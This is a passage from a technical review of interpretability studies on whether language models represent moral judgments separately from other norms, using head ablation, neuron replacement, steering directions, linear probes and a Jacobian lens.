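The researchers then used 400 scenarios from ETHICS, a benchmark that others published in 2021. Half described acceptable conduct, such as training a large dog to shake hands, and half described unacceptable conduct, such as smothering a crying baby. Removing the ten heads reduced the gap between the two halves' average scores by 37 to 39%, while removing random heads reduced it by 1 to 3%. The heads therefore matter for sentences the researchers did not write. But all the scenarios concern morality, so this test cannot show whether the heads treat moral matters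 differently from other norms.

Removing the ten heads with the largest shares, which were not always the ten from the first search, typically lowered the moral gap by 41%. It had less effect on how the models ranked scenarios. With "morally" in the prompt, a typical model scored a random acceptable scenario above a random unacceptable one 90% of the time with the ten heads and 86% of the time without them. Other parts of the model must therefore contribute much of the judgment.

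Removing a head can also make it look less important than it is. Heimersheim and Nanda describe backup heads, which take over part of a job when another head stops doing it. In one study, the backups restored about 70% of what the original component had contributed.

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) report a more serious complication in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*. They studied how GPT-2, a small model from 2019, completes sentences such as "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to", where the answer is "Mary". They found two sets of internal connections, each about 4% of the model's total. With either set left in place and all other connections cut, the model still gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one every time. The two sets had only 96 connections in common out of 2,351.

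If moral verdicts work similarly, the ten heads could belong to one of several routes, and another could be specifically moral. Liga and colleagues searched for heads with a moral preference and found none that passed their controls, which is evidence against a moral route. But they measured heads individually before grouping them, so they might have missed a route that depends on a particular combination of heads. Completing a sentence with a name is also very different from judging conduct, so the GPT-2 result shows only that a separate moral route is a realistic possibility.

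### Neurons and a direction that every verdict shares

Neurons show a similar overlap. Liga and colleagues recorded how each neuron's activity changed from the better version of a pair to the worse one. In the late layers, the changes on moral pairs correlated with those on other-norm pairs at 0.70 to 0.94, depending on the model. A neuron that becomes more active when "comforting" changes to "mocking" will therefore usually do the same when "inspecting" the tent changes to "forgetting" it. The correlation between other-norm and descriptive pairs was somewhat lower, at 0.45 to 0.88.

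With the cue word, removing the neurons that changed most consistently lowered the verdict gap for both moral and other-norm pairs in most models. Without the cue word, the gap grew in some of the larger models. Because of this inconsistency, the correlations are better evidence of overlap than the removal results.

The researchers also found one direction that shifts every kind of verdict. To find it, they took the hidden state at the last word, three quarters of the way through the model, and averaged the difference between the better and worse versions across half the pairs. They then added this difference to the hidden state while the model judged the other half.

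In all 14 models, one such addition made the score more favourable for both versions of a pair, by 40 to 240% of the pair's verdict gap. In the earlier invented example, forgetting the tent scores −0.30 and the gap is 0.65. A rise of 40% of that gap would bring the score to −0.04, nearly neutral. The same direction raised scores for moral, other-norm and descriptive pairs, with or without the word "morally".

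According to the study's main text, the researchers calculated this direction from other-norm pairs only, but according to its appendix they also used moral pairs. The discrepancy matters less than it might, because they also calculated the moral and other-norm directions separately. The similarity between the two was 0.72 to 0.94, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated.

Part of this overlap may come from how the study measures verdicts. Every pair uses the same 28 answer words, so by the late layers a model has to raise or lower the probability of words such as "good" and "wrong" whatever the pair is about. Separate processes for judging cruelty and carelessness could both end in that step. The shared direction would then reflect how the model expresses approval, and would reveal little about how it decided what to approve of.

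### Good and bad luck

On the general-norm reading, the heads respond to judgments of conduct. The descriptive pairs seemed to support this at first. The heads carried about a fifth more of the effect on other-norm pairs than on pairs about good and bad harvests or ripe and unripe fruit, where nobody does anything right or wrong.

But these descriptive pairs also mention no person, so Liga and colleagues used the 58 later pairs in which someone has good or bad luck, such as winning or losing a raffle.

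| Comparison of the heads' shares | Without "morally" | With "morally" |
|---|---|---|
| Other-norm pairs ÷ pairs about a person's luck | 1.00 | 1.11 |
| Pairs about a person's luck ÷ pairs about things | 1.22 | 1.08 |

Without the cue word, the heads carried the same share when someone lost a raffle as when someone forgot a tent. The difference of about a fifth was entirely between phrases about people and phrases about things. With the cue word, the pairs about luck fell roughly halfway between the other two kinds.

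The heads therefore seem to belong to a circuit (a group of parts that work together) for telling good from bad in general. Even for the pairs about things, they carried about four times the share that ten random heads did. "Normative" would be too narrow a label for them, as "moral" was.

It is less certain that the presence of a person explains the remaining difference. "Winning the raffle at the village fair" begins with a verb, like the phrases about conduct, whereas the phrases about things, such as "The harvest after a season of steady rain", are all noun phrases. The heads may carry a larger share on phrases that begin with a verb. Pairs such as "Ripening on the vine" and "Rotting on the vine", which begin with a verb but involve no person, would help separate the two explanations. Also, language models rather than human annotators checked the pairs about luck.

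Other studies have looked for a general sense of good and bad without asking models about conduct. *Negative Before Positive* (2026) compared models' internal responses to good and bad news in academic, career and personal life, such as a benign biopsy result and one that requires further treatment. In every model, the difference between good and bad news was significant in at least two of the three areas, so no single topic produced it. *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models* (2025) used 80 positive and negative words, such as "Correct" and "Incorrect", to define a "valence axis", a direction in the hidden state that runs from bad to good.

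Researchers could compare the valence axis with the direction that moved every verdict in the study by Liga and colleagues. If removing the axis also removed the direction's effect on judgments of cruelty and rudeness, the shared part would probably be a general distinction between good and bad that isn't specific to norms. A direction calculated from descriptive pairs alone had a similarity of 0.62 to 0.88 with the one from moral and other-norm pairs, which is an early sign of this.

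### Choosing between two options

A judgment need not involve words such as "good" or "wrong", so Liga and colleagues also tested the effect of removing the ten heads when models choose between the two versions of a pair, labelled "A" and "B". Removing the heads should impair these choices if the heads help a model to evaluate, but should matter much less if they mainly help it to pick an evaluative word.

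Removing the heads typically reduced the preference for the better option by 24% on moral pairs and 21% on other-norm pairs, compared with 5% and 7% for random heads. In two instruction-tuned models, however, removing the heads increased the preference. The researchers had decided beforehand to call the heads necessary for such choices only if, in more than half of the models, removing them reduced this preference more than removing any of the random sets did. This happened in only 6 of the 14 models on moral pairs and 7 on other-norm pairs, so the results did not meet their standard.

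Heads can also matter for reasons unrelated to evaluation. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) points out that heads with simple functions, such as attending to the previous word or detecting a repeated one, contribute to many different tasks. The researchers therefore added a control question about which option contained a particular word. Answering it requires reading the options and choosing a label, but not judging conduct.

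In the typical model, removing the ten heads affected this control about as little as removing random heads. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing them reduced the preference by 44% on moral choices but only 15% on the control, which suggests that they help with evaluation itself. But in Gemma-2B and Qwen2.5-3B, removing them eliminated the preference in both tasks, so the results from these two of the six models give no evidence that the heads evaluate anything.

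The evidence for a shared evaluation circuit is therefore strongest when the model answers in evaluative words. In some models, the heads also help with choices that use no such words. In the others, the model may make these choices through different parts, which could distinguish moral matters from manners even though the ten heads do not. The test with two options found no sign of this, but it measured only what happened without the ten heads, not which parts replaced them.

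### Larger models and longer answers

The main pattern was much the same in the smallest and largest models tested, but the largest had 14 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading systems of 2026. A larger model could have room for more specialised parts, or it could rely even more on shared ones.

The test phrases are also short, clear and in English. They show how a model responds when a single change, such as from "comforting" to "mocking", determines the verdict. In a long account of a quarrel, the model would first have to find the relevant facts, and it might use different heads to find an injury than to find a breach of manners. Researchers cannot easily apply activation patching to ordinary stories because it needs two closely matched versions of a prompt.

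Instruction tuning barely changed how the effect was divided among the heads. On the new moral pairs, the heads' shares of the effect in a base model and in its tuned version had a correlation of 0.88 to 0.96 in six of the seven cases and 0.78 in the other. But these tests gave the tuned models plain text rather than a chat, and the division might be different when the models reply to a user.

The study also did not examine written reasoning. The researchers measured a verdict at the word where it would appear, but a chatbot may write several paragraphs before reaching one. It might first identify who was hurt, then discuss whether that person had agreed to the risk, and only then call the act wrong. Any specifically moral processing could happen during those earlier steps, before the ten heads help produce the final word.

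## Do models hold a separate representation of moral matters?

The ten heads contribute about equally to verdicts on cruelty, rudeness and carelessness, but a model could still represent moral matters separately somewhere in its hidden states. Three studies from 2026 looked for such a representation.

### Finding a direction for a concept

The simplest way to find a direction is to compare averages. A researcher runs a model on many phrases about moral wrongs and many comparison phrases, saves the hidden state at the last word of each, and subtracts:

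direction = average hidden state for the moral phrases − average hidden state for the comparison phrases

Suppose a hidden state had only two numbers, and the averages were (3, 1) for moral phrases and (1, 1) for phrases about etiquette. The difference is (2, 0), so only the first number affects a phrase's position along the direction. A new phrase with the hidden state (2.8, 4) would look moral, because its first number is closer to 3 than to 1. Real hidden states have thousands of numbers, but the calculation is the same.

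The other common method is a linear probe, a classifier that multiplies each number in the hidden state by a weight and adds up the results:

total = w₁ × h₁ + w₂ × h₂ + … + b

Here h₁ and h₂ are numbers from the hidden state, w₁ and w₂ are their weights, and b is a constant. Training adjusts the weights and the constant until the total is positive for the moral phrases and negative for the others. The list of weights is also a direction. It can differ from the direction found by subtracting the averages, because a probe gives most weight to whatever best separates the training phrases, while subtracting the averages includes every difference between the two groups.

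The direction found by either method depends on the comparison phrases, so using neutral phrases causes the same problem here as in the search for moral neurons.

### Why a readable direction may not matter

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on models' inner workings, points out that a successful probe does not show that the model uses the information when it decides. A model might encode that a text concerns morality because this helps it predict the vocabulary of the next paragraph, but not use that information when reaching a verdict.

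*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) examines a probe that reads from the hidden states of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct whether a statement is true. The researchers split the probe's direction into SAE features and ranked them in two ways, by how closely each feature matched the probe and by how sensitive the model's answer was to it. The rankings overlapped by only about 12%. Removing features that ranked highly on both flipped up to 27% of the model's answers, compared with 6% for the same number of features that ranked highly only on matching the probe and 1% for random features.

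*Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) reports a similar gap in Qwen3 14B. Researchers could often tell from the model's hidden state which broader category something belongs to, but changing the state along the directions they used to read the category only weakly affected the words the model predicted.

Researchers therefore have to remove or add the direction and see whether the answer changes. Adding it, called steering, is the weaker test. It shows only that the direction *can* change the answer, because steering may push the hidden state somewhere it would not usually go.

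### Moral concerns compared with social norms

*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, by Chenxiao Yu and colleagues, used averages to look for directions representing five concerns that Haidt and others have proposed as foundations of human morality: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. The study covered seven base models and their instruction-tuned versions. The largest had 70 billion parameters, five times as many as the largest model in the study by Liga and colleagues.

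The researchers began with published one-sentence vignettes, such as one about a girl who laughs at another student for forgetting her lines in a school play. GPT-5 mini wrote more in the same style and experts reviewed them, for a total of at least 216 vignettes per moral concern. Another 216 described breaches of social norms. The researchers subtracted the average hidden state for the social-norm vignettes from the average for each moral concern. They chose this control because of Turiel's distinction between moral and conventional rules, so the contrast resembles the one between hitting and wearing pyjamas.

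They then tested the directions on Reddit posts that people had labelled by moral concern. A direction for care, for example, should give higher scores to posts about care than to comparison posts. In the base models, the two groups' scores differed by 0.16 to 0.71 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much scores vary within a group). The average difference was largest in Qwen2.5-7B, at 0.59. In that model, a random moral post outscored a random comparison post about 66% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

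So the base models already held some of this information, but the two groups of posts overlapped heavily. These figures are probably too high, because the researchers reported the layer at which each concern separated best. They also excluded layers where the comparison posts scored higher, which made up a third of the layers in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B and a quarter of those in Llama-3.1-70B.

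Instruction tuning affected the separation differently across models. It increased the separation for care by 0.35 in Llama-3.1-8B and for sanctity by 0.25 in Mistral-7B. In Qwen2.5-7B, it reduced the separation for all five concerns, by 0.09 to 0.34. The separation hardly changed in Llama-3.1-70B, but reversals fell from 25% to 3% of layers in that model and from 33% to 4% in Llama-3.1-8B.

### Morality, topic or severity?

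These directions are more informative because the control is social norms rather than neutral text, but they may still capture much besides morality.

Chenxiao Yu and colleagues describe the Reddit comparison posts as social-norm posts in some places and as non-moral posts in others. If the posts had no moral content, the Reddit result shows only that the directions distinguish moral discussion from other discussion.

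Topic clearly plays a part. The researchers found the SAE features that best matched each direction and had GPT-5.1 describe the texts that activated them most. Experts checked the descriptions. In the tuned Llama-3.1-8B, several care features responded to accounts of suffering and atrocity, but another responded to health advice, including an article about preventing cavities in children. One authority feature responded to job titles such as "assistant professor". A text can mention an assistant professor without judging anyone's conduct, so these features seem to follow subjects that tend to come up alongside a moral concern.

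Severity is harder to rule out as an explanation. The researchers checked that the vignettes were of similar length and that the moral ones were not all more negative in tone. On a scale from −1 to 1, a program that rates the emotional tone of words gave the social-norm vignettes an average of 0.01, compared with −0.19 for authority and 0.21 for loyalty. A single shared negative tone therefore can't explain the results. But the loyalty vignettes describe disloyal acts and had the most positive tone, so this measure is a poor guide to how wrong an act is. People rated the moral vignettes about 3.4 out of 5 for wrongness on average, but apparently did not rate the social-norm vignettes. If the moral acts were worse, the directions may partly distinguish serious wrongs from minor ones.

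The study also lacks a baseline, because nobody measured how well a direction would separate, for example, breaches of dress codes from bad table manners. When Liga and colleagues made that kind of comparison with SAE features, moral pairs usually stood out no more than other norms did unless the prompt contained a moral cue word.

### Steering towards a moral concern

Chenxiao Yu and colleagues tested whether their directions affect answers by adding them to the hidden state, or subtracting them from it, while the models rated statements from a questionnaire about the five concerns. The largest changes were 20% of the hidden state's typical length. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and concern, ratings for the matching concern rose steadily as they added more of the direction and fell as they subtracted it. The effects were often modest. For the tuned Llama-3.1-8B, the reported slope implies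 that the largest addition raised ratings by about 0.3 points on the five-point scale.

The directions can evidently change answers to moral questions. It is unknown whether they affect only moral judgments, because the researchers did not ask the steered models to judge bad manners, carelessness or poor reasoning. They gave 11 of the models a general knowledge test, and accuracy fell by at most 2.25 percentage points. Steering therefore did no great damage to the models, but knowing facts is very different from judging conduct, so the test does not show whether steering also changes judgments that aren't moral.

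For the moral questionnaire, the researchers also reported only each direction's effect on the matching concern. A direction that raised a model's ratings of every statement would have produced the same result. That explanation doesn't work for a second questionnaire, about personal values, because the researchers first subtracted each model's average rating. They steered from authority towards care and expected, for example, more emphasis on benevolence and less on tradition. About three quarters of the shifts matched their predictions. On a single question about political views, only 4 of 14 models shifted as predicted. Both tests compared one moral concern with another, so neither could distinguish moral judgments from judgments by other norms.

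Liga and colleagues partly filled this gap with a test on their own, smaller models. They subtracted the average for other-norm phrases from the average for moral phrases and added the resulting direction to the hidden state. All 14 models then gave more probability to "morality" or "ethics" when completing "is a matter of". But when the models judged the phrases as good or bad, the same addition lowered the scores for every kind of phrase. Adding a direction can therefore make a model classify more things as moral without specifically affecting its moral verdicts.

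### A component shared by six moral concerns

If a model represented care, fairness and loyalty as separate subjects with nothing in common, there would be little reason to say it had a representation of morality. In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) tested whether models do this, using three base models from Ai2, an American research institute. The main model was OLMo-2 1B, and the largest had about 7 billion parameters.

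The test used 240 pairs of sentences, each made up of a moral sentence and a neutral one of similar length, structure and topic. Reblitz-Richardson trained six linear probes at every layer, one for each of the five concerns above and one for liberty. Most of the probes separated moral from neutral sentences almost perfectly even at the first layer, where the hidden state still mostly reflects individual words. Vocabulary alone may therefore have been enough to tell them apart.

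The relationship between the six directions is more informative. If all six probes detected the same thing, the similarity between their directions would be close to 1, and if they had nothing in common it would be close to 0. At a middle layer of OLMo-2 1B the average was 0.26. To see what this means, suppose that each direction consists of one common part and one part unrelated to the rest:

similarity between two directions = share of each direction's squared length that comes from the common part

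On that simple picture, about a quarter of each direction is common to all six. The common part appeared early in training. The average similarity rose from 0.06 before training to 0.34 after 5,000 steps, then declined slowly to 0.29 by step 36,000.

For comparison, Reblitz-Richardson trained probes in the same way on six non-moral concepts. Their average similarity was only 0.013. The concepts were:

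- sentiment
- register, meaning how formal a text is
- grammaticality
- tense
- number, meaning singular or plural
- topic

The comparison concepts, such as the past tense and formality, have little to do with one another, and none concerns how people should behave. The six moral concerns are all about people acting well or badly. The comparison shows that the method doesn't automatically produce similar directions, but it can't show that the part the moral directions share is specifically moral. That part could just as well represent norms in general.

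Probes for other norms would help to decide whether models represent moral matters separately. Suppose a researcher trained six more probes, for table manners, dress, personal safety, saving money, craftsmanship and checking evidence. The results in this table are invented.

| Similarity among moral concerns | Similarity among other norms | Similarity between moral concerns and other norms | Interpretation |
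|---|---|---|---|
| 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.26 | One component common to all norms |
| 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.01 | One component for moral concerns and another for other norms |
| 0.26 | 0.01 | 0.01 | A component found only among moral concerns |

The published figures, 0.26 and 0.013, are compatible with all three rows.

Reblitz-Richardson also cautions that the common part might represent emotional charge rather than morality, because moral sentences tend to be emotionally charged. Sentiment was one of the six comparison concepts, but one sentiment probe is not enough to show whether several emotional subjects would also have a common part. Testing this would require emotional but non-moral sentences, each paired with a neutral version. Reblitz-Richardson proposed this test but did not run it.

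When Reblitz-Richardson replaced the neutral twins with one shared set of 40 neutral statements, the average similarity among six non-moral concepts rose to 0.53, twice the figure for the moral concerns. Most of this similarity arises because subtracting the same neutral average from six unrelated averages leaves that neutral average in every difference. When all seven averages vary by similar amounts, the expected similarity is 0.5, even if the concepts have nothing in common. Chenxiao Yu and colleagues subtracted one social-norm average from all five of their concerns, so any similarity among their five directions would be poor evidence of a common moral component.

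Reblitz-Richardson also removed directions from the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2. Removing the direction for one concern disturbed the model's continuations about that concern more than those about the others. Reblitz-Richardson did not compare this with removing random directions, and treats the result as preliminary.

### The standard, without being asked for it

The models in the study by Liga and colleagues could usually name the standard that applied to a phrase. To find out whether the models also represent that standard when they are only judging, the researchers examined hidden states for prompts that name no standard, such as "Mocking a crying child at the playground is".

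They used a Jacobian lens, a method that uses a model's hidden state at an intermediate layer to estimate which words the model is likely to produce. An older method, the logit lens, converts that hidden state directly into word probabilities, skipping the remaining layers. A Jacobian lens approximates the effect of those layers first. It measures how small changes at the intermediate layer affect the last layer on average, then applies this average effect to the hidden state before converting it into probabilities.

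Because fitting the lens takes a lot of computation, the researchers used it only on the eight models with up to 3 billion parameters. At the best layer, 60 to 90% of the way through the model, the lens gave "morality" and "ethics" more probability for a random moral phrase than for a random other-norm phrase 95 to 99% of the time. For 77 to 89% of pairs in the Llama and Qwen models, the standard with the most probability was the one the annotators had chosen, compared with 20% for guessing. So these models distinguish the moral standard from the other four, and those four from one another, even though the prompt asks only for a verdict.

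The lens also provides a direction for the moral words. The researchers removed this direction from the hidden state, reversed it or replaced it with the direction for another standard. In most models, these changes lowered the moral verdict gap by 2 to 8%. In the tuned Gemma-2B, the gap fell by 9 to 11%, or by 19% when they reversed the direction. The gap for other norms fell about half as much or not at all, and the descriptive gap barely changed. The effect was specific to moral pairs in seven of the eight models.

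A fall of 2 to 11% in a typical gap of 0.71 is a change of 0.01 to 0.08. Removing the ten attention heads had a larger effect, about 18% without the cue word, but it weakened verdicts on other norms at least as much. The lens result is small but hard to attribute to selection, because the researchers derived the direction from words such as "morality" rather than from the pairs they tested it on.

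### Neurons that follow the situation

Liga and colleagues also looked for neurons that respond differently to moral and other-norm pairs. Tens of thousands of neurons per model met this criterion, and counting them could not show whether the difference came from the standard being applied or from the topic. They therefore used half of the pairs to choose the 25 neurons in each layer whose responses differed most, then replaced each neuron's activity with its average while the model judged the other half.

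Without the cue word, this specifically weakened moral verdicts in four models, all from the Llama family. Changes are measured relative to the effect of replacing random neurons.

| Model | Change in moral verdict gap | Change in other-norm verdict gap |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | −9% | −1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −8% | −2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −5% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | −9% | +1% |

The other ten models showed no such effect. In Qwen2.5-3B, verdicts on other norms weakened as much as moral ones, and in Gemma-2B the moral gap grew by 13%. Only Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct showed a fall specific to moral verdicts when the prompt included "morally", and that fall was 3%.

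Even in the four Llama models, the neurons may not respond specifically to morality. The researchers tested them on the twins, in which the same harm falls either on someone else or on the agent. Replacing the neurons weakened the verdicts on both versions about equally, except in the two 8-billion-parameter models, where the moral verdict fell by one or two percentage points more. In the seatbelt example, the neurons therefore seem to respond mainly to the danger in the car and hardly at all to whether the driver or a child is at risk.

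The hidden state as a whole contains more information about which member of a pair is moral than these neurons do. A classifier trained on the main pairs and applied to the 23 twins without further training picked out the moral member 90% of the time, against 50% for guessing. It could tell the twins apart in all 14 models. As in the labelling test, topic can't explain this result.

The few words that differ within a twin show who bears the consequences, as in "your child's seatbelt" and "your own seatbelt". A classifier that only detected mentions of another person might therefore succeed too. That probably isn't the whole explanation, because the main pairs also included etiquette phrases about hosts and other people, which the classifier had to treat as non-moral.

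### One way of judging, with a label attached

A teacher who marks history and geography essays on the same scale still knows which subject each essay belongs to. A model could similarly hold a category for each phrase and have only one way of reaching a verdict. This invented rule allows the category to have a slight influence:

verdict gap = general evaluation × (1 + 0.05 × moral category)

The moral category is 1 for a moral pair and 0 for any other. Suppose the general evaluation is 0.68 for both the child and the tent.

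| Pair | Ordinary gap | After removing the category | After removing a fifth of the general evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comforting or mocking a child | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.57 |
| Inspecting or forgetting a tent | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.54 |

In this imaginary model, removing the category lowers the moral gap by 5% and leaves the other gap unchanged, much as in the lens experiment. Removing part of the general evaluation lowers both gaps by 20%, much as removing the ten heads did. A probe could read the category perfectly even though it has little effect on the verdict.

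The methods also measure different things. Copying a head's output between a phrase about comforting a child and one about mocking a child changes the information about which act is better, but not the category, since both are moral matters. This experiment can show whether moral verdicts pass through different heads from other verdicts, but it cannot detect a category that both phrases share. Probes and lenses can detect that category because they compare moral phrases with phrases about other things. Finding a clear moral category with probes or lenses is therefore consistent with finding shared heads by copying.

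The rule is only an illustration, and the category's real influence may be less regular. In larger models or longer passages of reasoning, the category could also affect which facts a model considers before it reaches a verdict.

### Where the studies still disagree

The studies differ on whether models represent morality as one thing or several. Chenxiao Yu and colleagues conclude that models separate moral content into several irreducible dimensions, which they take as support for theories with more than one moral foundation. Reblitz-Richardson also found distinct directions but emphasizes what they have in common. When Reblitz-Richardson grouped hidden states for moral sentences without using the labels, the groups barely matched the six concerns, scoring at most 0.03 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. A trained probe can easily find the concerns, but they are not the main way in which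 the model's hidden states for moral sentences differ.

Loyalty and authority were close together in both studies, but the results for sanctity differed. It was the most isolated concern in 12 of the 14 models that Chenxiao Yu and colleagues tested, while in OLMo-2 1B it grouped with care at 10 of 16 layers. The studies used different models and different comparison sentences, and either could explain the difference. Liga and colleagues put harm, fairness, honesty, consent, property and loyalty into a single moral group, so their main results cannot settle the matter.

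The two studies also differ on which models use the category. Chenxiao Yu and colleagues found the clearest separation of any base model in Qwen2.5-7B, yet replacing its category neurons did not weaken its moral verdicts. The base version of Llama-3.1-8B had unstable directions that often reversed between layers, but its category neurons had a small effect specific to moral matters. The comparison is rough because the studies used different texts and methods, but it suggests that clear separation is a poor guide to how much a model relies on the category.

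The effect of instruction tuning is also uncertain. Tuning reduced the separation of all five concerns in Qwen2.5-7B, but when Liga and colleagues gave that model five examples, the base version named the right standard in 86% of cases and the tuned version in 87%. Tuning may have rearranged the information so that a direction fitted to short vignettes separates Reddit posts less well, without changing how well the model can tell a moral matter from a prudential one.
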